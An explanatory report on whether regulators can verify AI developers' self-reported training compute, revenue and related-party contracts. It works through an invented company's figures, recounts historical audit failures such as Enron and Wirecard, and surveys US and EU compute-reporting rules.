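# Can governments audit what AI developers report about their computing power and finances?

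## What would a regulator have to check?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train artificial-intelligence models at or near the largest scale. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and it costs enough that several of these companies depend on outside investors. Safety regulators want to know how much computing power, or compute, went into a model. Shareholders and lenders want to know what the company earned and what it owes, while tax authorities want to know the terms on which money and intellectual property moved between the company and its affiliates. In nearly every case, the developer supplies this information itself.

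What it would take to check such answers is easier to see with a page in hand. Suppose that Larkfield AI, an invented company, sends out a one-page report with these lines:

- Compute: training our newest model took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Revenue: $4.0 billion in the last financial year.
- Cloud contract: $6 billion over four years for computing capacity from Bastion Cloud, which owns 15% of our shares, on market terms.

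### The compute count

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how laws use totals of these operations, distinguishes the number of operations in a whole training process from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. Larkfield's threshold is for the total number of operations in training.

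One common way to reach the total is to multiply. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Utilisation is the share of the chip's maximum arithmetic rate that the work achieves, and it stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta. Suppose Larkfield ran 20,000 chips for 2,500 hours, which makes 50 million accelerator-hours, on chips with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

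50,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of calculation for a real and much smaller model from the Italian firm Engineering Group. The main phase of training took about 235,000 accelerator-hours at 21% utilisation, and all phases together came to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the 10^25 at which EU law adds duties. The developer supplied every input, but an outsider can check whether the inputs are consistent. For one middle phase, the paper reports roughly 12,000 accelerator-hours from 64 chips over seven days, but 64 chips can supply only 10,752 in that time. Rounding probably explains the gap, since a run of a little under eight days would close it, and the phase contributed only about 2% of the total. An auditor would still ask about the gap and would need the cluster's job logs to resolve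 it.

For Larkfield's line, that evidence would be logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, measurements of utilisation, and purchase or rental records for the 20,000 chips. Disputes over utilisation would change the figure only a little, because the same hours give 6.8 × 10^25 at 38% and 7.7 × 10^25 at 43%. Omitted work matters more. If Larkfield left out 20 million accelerator-hours of further training at the same utilisation, the true total would be just over 10^26. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, there was also no agreed rule in 2024 on how to measure the total. The paper treats fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model) as too small to make much difference, except for a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice the compute of its initial training.

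Safety regulators rely on the compute count because some laws place duties on developers above a compute threshold. A developer slightly above the threshold could avoid those duties by reporting a number slightly below it. The parties to any agreement to slow AI development would also rely on the count, and a party would gain more by understating it, because it could keep training while its rivals held back. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists purposes of verification that include detecting and deterring such violations and letting honest parties prove that they complied. A developer seeking investment might prefer to overstate its compute, so a regulator cannot assume that every error is an understatement.

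### The revenue figure

Larkfield's managers prepare its accounts. The accounts are audited once an independent accountant has examined them and given a written opinion on whether they are fair. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, requires audited accounts from publicly held companies. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002), written for investors, describes procedures that can include inspecting books and records, observing, asking questions and obtaining confirmations. To check the $4.0 billion, an auditor might match a sample of customer contracts to invoices and bank receipts, ask some customers directly what they owe, and look for next year's subscriptions booked as this year's sales. Investors and lenders rely on the result. A company that overstates its revenue can sell shares at a higher price or borrow on easier terms.

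The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 3101*, auditors giving an opinion on a company's accounts seek "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. They examine the evidence "on a test basis", so they do not look at every transaction. Management remains responsible for the accounts.

A material misstatement is an error or omission large enough to change a reasonable reader's decision. Some companies and auditors treated anything under 5% as too small to matter, but SEC staff rejected relying on that threshold alone in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, triggers a manager's bonus or affects compliance with a loan's terms. Suppose Larkfield's true revenue was $3.88 billion, about 3% less than it reported, and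 its bank can recall a loan if revenue falls below $3.9 billion. The overstatement would be material because it hides the bank's right to recall the loan.

Auditors also look at internal controls, the company's own procedures for keeping its records complete and correct. For example, a company may bar the salesperson who signs a contract from also recording the revenue. Most US public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains. These controls work better against honest mistakes than against a dishonest chief executive, because people can collude to get round them and managers can override them, as the PCAOB's *AS 2201* acknowledges. They also cover only financial reporting, so Larkfield could have excellent controls over its invoices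 and none over the logs behind its compute count.

### The cloud contract

The deal with Bastion is a transfer arrangement, a contract that moves money, compute or intellectual property between a developer and its affiliates, investors or suppliers. Bastion is probably also a related party, meaning a person or company with enough ownership or influence to affect the terms of a deal with the reporting company. The two firms may therefore have agreed on terms that unrelated firms would have refused. Bastion might undercharge Larkfield to make Larkfield's costs look low, or it might invest money that Larkfield promptly returns as cloud fees, in effect funding its own sales.

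Under the PCAOB's *AS 2410*, an auditor who finds a significant deal of this kind must read the underlying documents, test management's explanation of its business purpose and check whether the company approved it under its own rules. Warning signs in the standard include sales in which the seller funds the buyer, and "round-trip" deals in which each side gives and receives similar amounts. The PCAOB's *Related Parties* (2014) reported continuing weaknesses in auditors' scrutiny of such transactions, years after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

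Larkfield's phrase "on market terms" may be the hardest claim on the page to confirm. The PCAOB concedes that, outside routine business, management may have no way of knowing what terms unrelated companies would have agreed to, or whether they would have made the deal at all. If the accounts include such a claim, the auditor cannot find enough evidence for it, and management refuses to change it, the auditor should give a qualified or adverse opinion. Larkfield would therefore do better to delete the phrase.

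The contract can also distort reported revenue. If Bastion overpays Larkfield by $300 million for AI services and Larkfield overpays Bastion by the same amount for computing, Larkfield's profit does not change, but its revenue is overstated by $300 million. SEC staff say that a material overstatement of revenue misleads readers even if an equal overstatement of expenses cancels its effect on earnings.

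Tax authorities have a different concern about transfer arrangements. They look at transfer pricing, the setting of prices for dealings between companies in the same group, because those prices determine where the group pays tax on its profit. If Larkfield licensed its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for $100 million a year, when an unrelated firm would have paid $600 million, $500 million of profit would leave the United States each year. Section 482 of the US tax code allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to adjust the income of companies under common control. According to the IRS's *Transfer pricing* page, the test is whether the price gives the result that unrelated parties would have reached in the same circumstances. Tax lawyers call this the arm's-length principle, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, describes it as the international consensus. US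 regulations quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Transfer Pricing* guide allow the test to use comparable transactions because identical ones are rare, but even comparable ones may be scarce for a licence to a frontier model.

Section 482 would probably not apply to the Bastion contract, because a 15% shareholder does not usually control a company. The same deal can therefore need special scrutiny in the accounts but count as ordinary business for transfer pricing. Larkfield would also like to report a large profit to investors and a small one to the IRS. Comparing the two sets of figures is therefore worthwhile, although tax and accounting rules differ enough that a gap alone would not prove misreporting.

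### Reporting, auditing, verifying and enforcing

When a government office receives Larkfield's page, it knows only what Larkfield claims. Much of current AI law in the United States relies on roughly this kind of self-reporting. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Even an unchecked filing has some value, because a false report may expose the developer to a penalty later. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's view is that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

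In an audit, someone examines records and systems they did not produce and states a conclusion. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into developing a method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. Different organisations can do each part. For Larkfield's compute count, a regulator might write the rule on which training runs to include, a private firm might collect the logs, and the regulator might then decide whether the logs support the total.

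But Larkfield controls those logs. If its engineers deleted records of 20 million accelerator-hours before the audit, a competent auditor could find nothing wrong with what remained. Verification means establishing that a figure is true using evidence that the developer reporting it does not control, such as a cloud company's bills, a chipmaker's delivery records or electricity meter readings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the word more loosely, to mean one party's ability to attest to another's actions. The board considers compute promising to verify because large clusters are physical and hard to hide, and because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

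Financial audits already include some outside verification, such as a bank confirming a balance directly to the auditor. For compute, the outside party may have a conflict of interest or may not exist. Bastion could confirm how many hours Larkfield rented, but Bastion owns 15% of Larkfield and profits if Larkfield does well. If Larkfield trained the model in its own data centre, perhaps nobody else recorded the hours.

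Enforcement is what the state does about a false figure or a refusal to provide one, such as imposing a fine, ordering the developer to correct its accounts or raising its tax bill. Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their account of auditing. The separation is useful because a private auditor can withhold a clean opinion but cannot fine anyone. Governments can also use strong powers without anyone having checked a developer's figures. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

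### State capacity and the bodies that might use it

State capacity is a public body's ability to carry out its task, which here requires five things: legal power, staff, money, access and independence. Legal power is the authority to demand logs from Larkfield and Bastion and to punish a refusal. Staff means enough people with the right mix of skills, because an accountant may miss an implausible utilisation figure and a chip engineer may miss a round-trip contract. Money pays for those people and their tools. Access means that officials can reach the records, machines and employees in practice, which a legal right does not guarantee if the company can fight it in court for years. Independence means freedom from the company under examination and from politicians who would welcome a particular answer.

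Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, use a similar list of independence, resources, competence and access. They treat a public body's mandate as a source of access. Legal power should be listed separately because a regulator that Larkfield would rather avoid needs a law to get records that an auditor hired by Larkfield can get by contract. The nine-regime comparison also suggests a trade-off between independence and resources. Public bodies tend to be independent but slow to add resources, whereas auditors chosen by a company can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient if they hope to be chosen again.

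Several bodies could examine parts of Larkfield's page, most of them only one or two lines of it.

| Body | Role | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates US securities markets | Revenue and related-party disclosures of companies that file accounts with it |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Oversees the auditors of US public companies | The auditor's work on those accounts |
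| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Collects US federal taxes | Taxable income, and prices between companies under common control |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Runs export controls within the US Commerce Department | Exports of controlled chips and technology, which bear on compute indirectly |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose AI models within the European Commission | Compute counts of models on the EU market |
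| US state authorities | Apply state AI laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports, and compute where it decides which developers a law covers |

This division of labour leaves a gap, as the missing 20 million accelerator-hours show. At $2 an hour, about what Ciarfaglia and colleagues assumed (in euros) for an older chip, those hours would cost $40 million, or 1% of Larkfield's revenue. Larkfield could record every dollar correctly as research spending, so its financial auditor would have no reason to object. The false number would be in the filing to the safety regulator. To catch it, someone would have to compare that filing with the cloud bills, notice that Larkfield had paid for 70 million hours but declared 50 million, and find out what the other 20 million were for.

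## How did governments learn to audit complex companies?

Regulators of ordinary companies took decades to begin routinely checking a company's figures against records kept by others, and they learned much of what they know after something had gone wrong. Four episodes, three American and one German, show what companies managed to hide and what officials lacked when they investigated.

### Railroads, 1887 to 1907

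Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads, which had to publish their rates and send the commission annual reports. A railroad could still publish one rate and secretly refund part of it to a favoured customer. A few powerful firms received these rebates, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation*. Railroads could also exaggerate how much capital stood behind their shares. dwkcommentaries' *President Theodore Roosevelt's "Decoration Day" Speech About the Railroads* summarises a May 1907 speech in which Roosevelt complained of "unconscionable stock-watering", meaning that railroads issued shares with no matching assets.

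Gordon's *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* reports that a string of Supreme Court decisions had left the ICC with few effective powers. The ICC was also short of staff, with only 104 employees in 1890, and had no effective way to make railroads keep their books the same way. One railroad could treat a new bridge as an asset and spread the cost over decades, while another charged the whole cost against a single year's profit. An official comparing their annual reports could not tell whether a difference came from the business or from the bookkeeping.

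The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the ICC the power to prescribe a uniform system of accounts, require standardised reports and inspect railroads' books. It also banned railroads from keeping any accounts that the commission had not prescribed or approved. The commission's orders became binding without court action, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act*. Its staff grew from 330 in 1907 to 527 in 1909, according to Citizendium's *Hepburn Act*. An order standardising railroad accounts took effect on 1 July 1907, twenty years after the ICC began work.

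The ICC needed the accounts because the same act let it set "reasonable" maximum rates, and it could hardly judge what was reasonable without knowing what it cost to run a railroad.

### Kreuger, McKesson and the private auditor

In the 1920s, the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger sold securities to American investors and lent the money to governments in exchange for national monopolies on matches. His main company, Kreuger & Toll, stood at the centre of several hundred others, and he kept their accounts largely secret. After his death in March 1932, investigators from the accounting firm Price Waterhouse found forged Italian government bonds and assets that did not exist. At the time, no US federal agency supervised sales of securities, and no general federal law required companies selling them to publish audited accounts.

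Kreuger's collapse added to the pressure for reform after the stock market crash of 1929. About a year after his fraud came to light, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies offering securities to the public to have independent accountants audit their books. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC.

Several senators suggested in 1933 that government auditors should inspect companies' accounts, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Accountants and others objected that the market was too large and complex, and Congress left the work to private firms. The SEC had legal authority over accounting and auditing standards, but it delegated most of the work of setting them to private bodies.

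A fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, exposed a weakness in the arrangement in December 1938. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was really a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He had forged invoices and warehouse records for a fictitious trade in crude drugs, and about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. The auditor was again Price Waterhouse. Its staff had checked the paperwork but had not visited the warehouses to see the stock or asked the supposed customers to confirm their debts, because normal practice required neither. The company's own treasurer grew suspicious and uncovered the fraud.

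In 1939, the accountants' professional body told auditors to make two simple checks, observing the counting of stock and confirming directly with customers what they owed. These changes persuaded the SEC to let the profession keep writing its own standards, which it did for another six decades.

### Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company that had largely become a trading firm, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had hidden debts in special-purpose entities, companies set up for a narrow task such as holding one asset. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. An entity with $100 million of capital therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider and could borrow the other $97 million without adding to Enron's reported debt.

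Some of the outsiders were not independent. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and people who worked for him ran several of the partnerships on the other side of these deals. In 2000 Enron sold one of these partnerships "dark fiber" (rights to use cables that were not yet ready to carry data) for $100 million. The fiber was apparently worth $33 million, and Enron booked a gain of $67 million. The buyer could accept that price because Enron had promised to compensate the buyer's investors if the fiber lost value. In November 2001, Enron brought two entities and a related partnership back into its accounts, which cut its reported net income over four years by roughly $500 million. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* reports that the structure included 3,500 entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands.

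Part of this was public. Footnote 16 of Enron's annual report for 2000 described transactions with an unnamed related party in seven paragraphs. A reader had to find a separate filing to learn that the senior officer involved was Fastow.

The SEC did not carry out a regular review of that annual report or the two before it. The responsible division had about 330 people for more than 17,000 companies, and it gave priority to companies selling shares for the first time. In the 2001 fiscal year, it reviewed at least the financial statements in 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, or 16%. It aimed to review each company every three years, counting from the end of the last review. It had finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so Enron was not due again until 2002. SEC staff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they would not have selected the 2000 report under their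 other criteria either.

The Senate staff thought that a reviewer would probably have asked about footnote 16. That seems right, but the questions might not have revealed much. One SEC employee described a review as a "desk audit", in which staff checked that a filing was complete, clear and consistent. The SEC relied on the auditor to test the numbers, so a routine review might well miss a lie about revenue.

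Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had reasons not to audit the company too rigorously. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. It had also helped structure some of the transactions it then audited. In June 2000 the SEC had proposed banning auditors from selling much of this consulting to the companies they audited. The accounting profession and members of Congress objected, and Enron's chief executive, at Andersen's urging, wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan. The final rule mainly required companies to disclose the fees they paid their auditors.

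The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July 2002, less than eight months after the bankruptcy. It barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and required lead audit partners to rotate every five years. It also required the SEC to review every company's filings at least once every three years. The act created the PCAOB, which ended the profession's control over its own standards and discipline. The PCAOB's independence was disputed before it had a chairman. CBS News' *Wall Street Watchdogs Get An 'F'* reported in October 2002 that House Democrats were criticising the SEC for reportedly rejecting one candidate, the pension-fund director John Biggs, amid opposition from Republicans and the industry.

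Reform took longer than eight months, however, counting from the early warning signs. Annual restatements of company accounts had risen from 3 in 1981 to 270 in 2001, and the SEC's chairman had warned in 1998 that the quality of financial reporting was declining.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from business that partner firms in Asia supposedly handled for it. It told its auditor that a trustee managed accounts holding €1.9 billion of the proceeds, about a quarter of its balance sheet. In June 2020, two Philippine banks said that the documents used as evidence of the money were false, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency within days.

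BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, treated Wirecard's parent company as a technology firm, so it directly supervised only the bank inside the group. Germany checked companies' accounts under a two-stage system created in the years after Enron. A small private panel examined the accounts first and depended on the company's cooperation. BaFin could generally step in only if the company refused to cooperate or BaFin doubted the panel's result. Besides lacking powers, BaFin misjudged who was likely to be lying. When the *Financial Times* reported allegations of false accounting at Wirecard in early 2019, BaFin asked the panel to look into them, but it also banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

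Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY failed for several years to ask a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. Accepted practice in 1938 did not require McKesson's auditors to contact its customers, but confirming cash balances with banks had been routine for generations by the time EY examined Wirecard.

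A German law that took effect in July 2021 gave BaFin stronger investigative powers, including searches, and tightened the rules on auditor rotation and liability. BaFin took sole charge of examining listed companies' accounts at the start of 2022. The reform came a year after Wirecard's collapse and about six years after the *Financial Times* first published doubts about the company's accounts.

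### How much fraud comes to light?

All these companies got caught, so they say little about how often a false account survives. Three economists found a way to estimate that from Andersen's downfall. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, reasoned that Andersen's former clients suddenly faced new auditors, suspicious journalists and investors hunting for the next Enron. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that surfaced among them was fraud that normal scrutiny would have missed. The share of fraud that normal scrutiny catches is then:

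rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients. Normal scrutiny would then be catching one fraud in three.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Its best estimate is that normal scrutiny catches 33% of such misconduct (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). Combining this rate with the number of frauds that surfaced, the study estimates that 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval: 7% to 14%).

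The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients, and there is fairly good evidence for it. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct in 1998–2000, the former clients did not look more fraudulent. The gap also disappeared in the same comparison for 2004–2006. The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. If it missed some, normal scrutiny catches even less than a third of frauds.

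The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. The best estimate combines only 21 frauds that auditors detected with 168 restatements, and a restatement is not necessarily a fraud. A nervous new auditor may have corrected accounts that a calmer one would have accepted, which would make normal scrutiny look less effective than it was. The securities fraud cases are allegations that companies settled, so no court established intent. "About a third" is probably a fair summary, but 33% is more precise than the evidence supports.

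The same economists had earlier studied who uncovers corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They narrowed these to 216 alleged frauds by keeping only large US companies and removing cases that looked frivolous. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find who had first brought it to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press later called the whistleblower.

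About 30% of the 216 cases came out through the company's own governance, according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010). The other 152 came to light in these ways:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
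| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The two groups with an official duty to police accounts, auditors and the SEC, found about one case in six. Employees and industry regulators did better partly because they come across the evidence in their normal work. Employees also respond to money. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. But of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that, as a result, they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

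After Enron, auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues link the auditors' increase to a tougher standard on fraud that the profession adopted in October 2002. But auditors were also reviewing Andersen's old clients in those years, so some of the improvement may have been temporary.

An agency with few staff does not need to catch every company that misreports. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of misstatements that inflated income, found that the largest 20% of detected cases made up 92% of the total amount. So it would make sense to concentrate on very large companies, although the SEC had the chance to examine one in 2001 and did not.

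### Does capacity follow scandal?

McKesson, Enron and Wirecard fit the common view that state capacity follows scandal, but the railroads fit it poorly. Railroad abuses were notorious for years, yet the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act* traces the act to a series of unpopular rate increases, which customers could see. Some of the regulated companies also wanted stricter rules. Major railroads supported an earlier law against rebates in 1903, partly because they preferred openness that applied to everyone over secret discounts for a few.

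Scandals also often fail to give governments new capacity to audit. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad collapsed and a huge fraud came to light at Equity Funding, an insurance and investment company. Congressional investigators asked why auditors had missed so much. Representative John Moss introduced a bill to create a new body to oversee accountants, but Congress never passed it. For the next 25 years, until Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, the profession's standard-setters answered mainly to a five-member board that the profession itself paid for.

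The Enron scandal led to reform where the Equity Funding scandal had not, partly because officials had a plan ready. Enron produced the votes to pass Sarbanes-Oxley, whose provisions on auditor independence borrowed heavily from the SEC's defeated proposal of 2000.

The capacity that governments build after a scandal may also work only against that kind of scandal. Germany set up its two-stage system in response to the scandals of the Enron era, and the system failed in the Wirecard case. Dyck and colleagues had warned in 2010 that other countries could not simply copy the SEC or American shareholder lawsuits, because detection in the United States depends on many people whose work is complementary. If only about a third of frauds surface, reformers learn mostly from the kinds that are easiest to expose.

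### What carries over to compute

The ICC had to define what a railroad's accounts should contain before it could call them false. Compute regulators need similar definitions, since the rules on which training runs to count are still unsettled. The lesson of McKesson's warehouses partly applies, because an inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, as an auditor counts drums of chemicals. But the count shows only how much work the chips could do, not what they computed in a given month or whether they sat idle.

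Bank balances are easier to check than computing work because two parties record them. Wirecard's €1.9 billion should have appeared as an asset in its own books and as a debt in a bank's books, so an auditor could expose the lie by asking the bank directly. When Larkfield runs a training job on its own chips, nobody else owes or is owed anything for the computation, so there may be no second record to check. If it rents chips from Bastion, the bill shows how many hours it used them but not what they computed.

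Financial frauds also tend to reach a point when someone needs the money. Lenders and trading partners lost confidence in Enron, and Wirecard had to prove that it had its cash. Larkfield, by contrast, could leave 20 million accelerator-hours out of its reports for years without running short of anything, which makes it less likely that a scandal would ever prompt reform.

Not everyone who exposes false accounts would have a reason to check a compute count either. Short sellers and analysts found 29% of the 152 cases, but they gain little from exposing a false FLOP total unless it moves a share price. A reward based on recovered money would pay nothing if no money was missing. But Larkfield's engineers would know about the omitted runs, just as employees know about false invoices, and they might be the most likely source of a tip.

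Timing also matters more. An auditor who reaches Wirecard a year late can still write to the bank, but Larkfield's logs may be gone by then. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

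## What must developers report about their compute?

What a regulator can check depends on what the law requires developers to disclose. Few of the laws that mention training compute require developers to report a total. Most set a compute threshold above which a developer must publish a safety plan or answer questions, and developers determine for themselves whether they have crossed it. Larkfield's reported 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would put it above the European threshold and below the American ones.

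### The American order of 2023

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, calls President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 the first working example of a compute threshold. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing what the order called dual-use foundation models had to describe their training activities, their security and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

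Until the department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. Companies had to report the computing power of their clusters but not the amount of computing used to train a model, because the training thresholds only determined who had to report.

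A developer could pass the limit on total operations with a cluster too small to report. Larkfield's 20,000 chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster limit, so Larkfield would not have had to report them. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The act is a strong basis for auditing because it lets the president demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds these powers by delegation. Under BIS's survey rules, a company that ignores a survey can face a subpoena and then a court order. Wilfully failing to give a complete and adequate answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors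 could also use the general federal law against false statements to charge a company that lied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. The Institute for Law & AI describes the survey as a one-off. In September, BIS proposed making the reports regular. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the survey a pilot.

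The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last such activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

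The quarterly email only had to identify the activity. BIS's questions had to cover training, security, ownership of the model and test results. BIS could add other topics, so it could have asked for a FLOP total, but it was not required to.

The proposal counted a multiplication and an addition performed together as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. It also defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning. But the limit applied to a "training run", which the proposal defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A company that trained one model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage exceeded the limit.

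### A second reporter

The 2023 order also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud providers, under emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks rather than the Defense Production Act. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that January, would have required US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and certify every year how they did it. Providers would also have had to explain how they detected the training of large models. The department could have assessed their compliance and requested an audit of their procedures.

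If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, according to FedScoop. This requirement came closer to verification than the rest of the order because someone other than the developer would have made the report. But it would have covered only foreign customers, so Bastion would have had nothing to report about Larkfield.

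### What the revocation left

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), when both rules were still proposals. The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports, but BIS's survey power comes from the Defense Production Act. A later administration could therefore send out another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

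Companies answered the 2024 survey, but their answers aren't public because BIS treats them all as confidential. The only hint of what they reported is an estimate in the September proposal that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS published that estimate more than seven months after it sent out the survey. If BIS had good compute counts from every major developer, it could presumably have given a narrower range, although it may have kept the estimate vague to protect the answers.

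Federal policy has since moved towards examining the models themselves. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government limited access to some frontier models before release. It also explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access may help officials find out what a model can do, but they would not learn from it how much compute went into the model.

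Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require measures such as incident reporting and testing before release. None had become law by late November 2026, according to a summary of a post by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The FRONTIER Act, which would introduce audits, is also still a bill.

### The European Union

EU law goes further and requires developers to record how much compute they used. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets this condition, and a compute estimate is the obvious evidence. The developer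 can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it.

The act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the computational resources used for training, and gives the number of FLOP as an example. Developers must keep the documentation up to date but have to hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. If Larkfield released its model in Europe, it would need to keep a compute count on file, though the AI Office might never read it.

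The act counts compute cumulatively. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the total includes pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate the total before a large training run begins, with an error of up to 30% allowed. Larkfield's report would exceed even that margin, because the missing 20 million accelerator-hours would put the true total 40% above the reported one.

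Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider responsible for the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. To apply that test, the company needs to know the original developer's compute count, or at least have a reasonable estimate of it.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but the act contains no formula for doing so (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

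Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3% would be $120 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer can be fined just for giving inaccurate information in reply to a request. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems, did not change these dates.

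### California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

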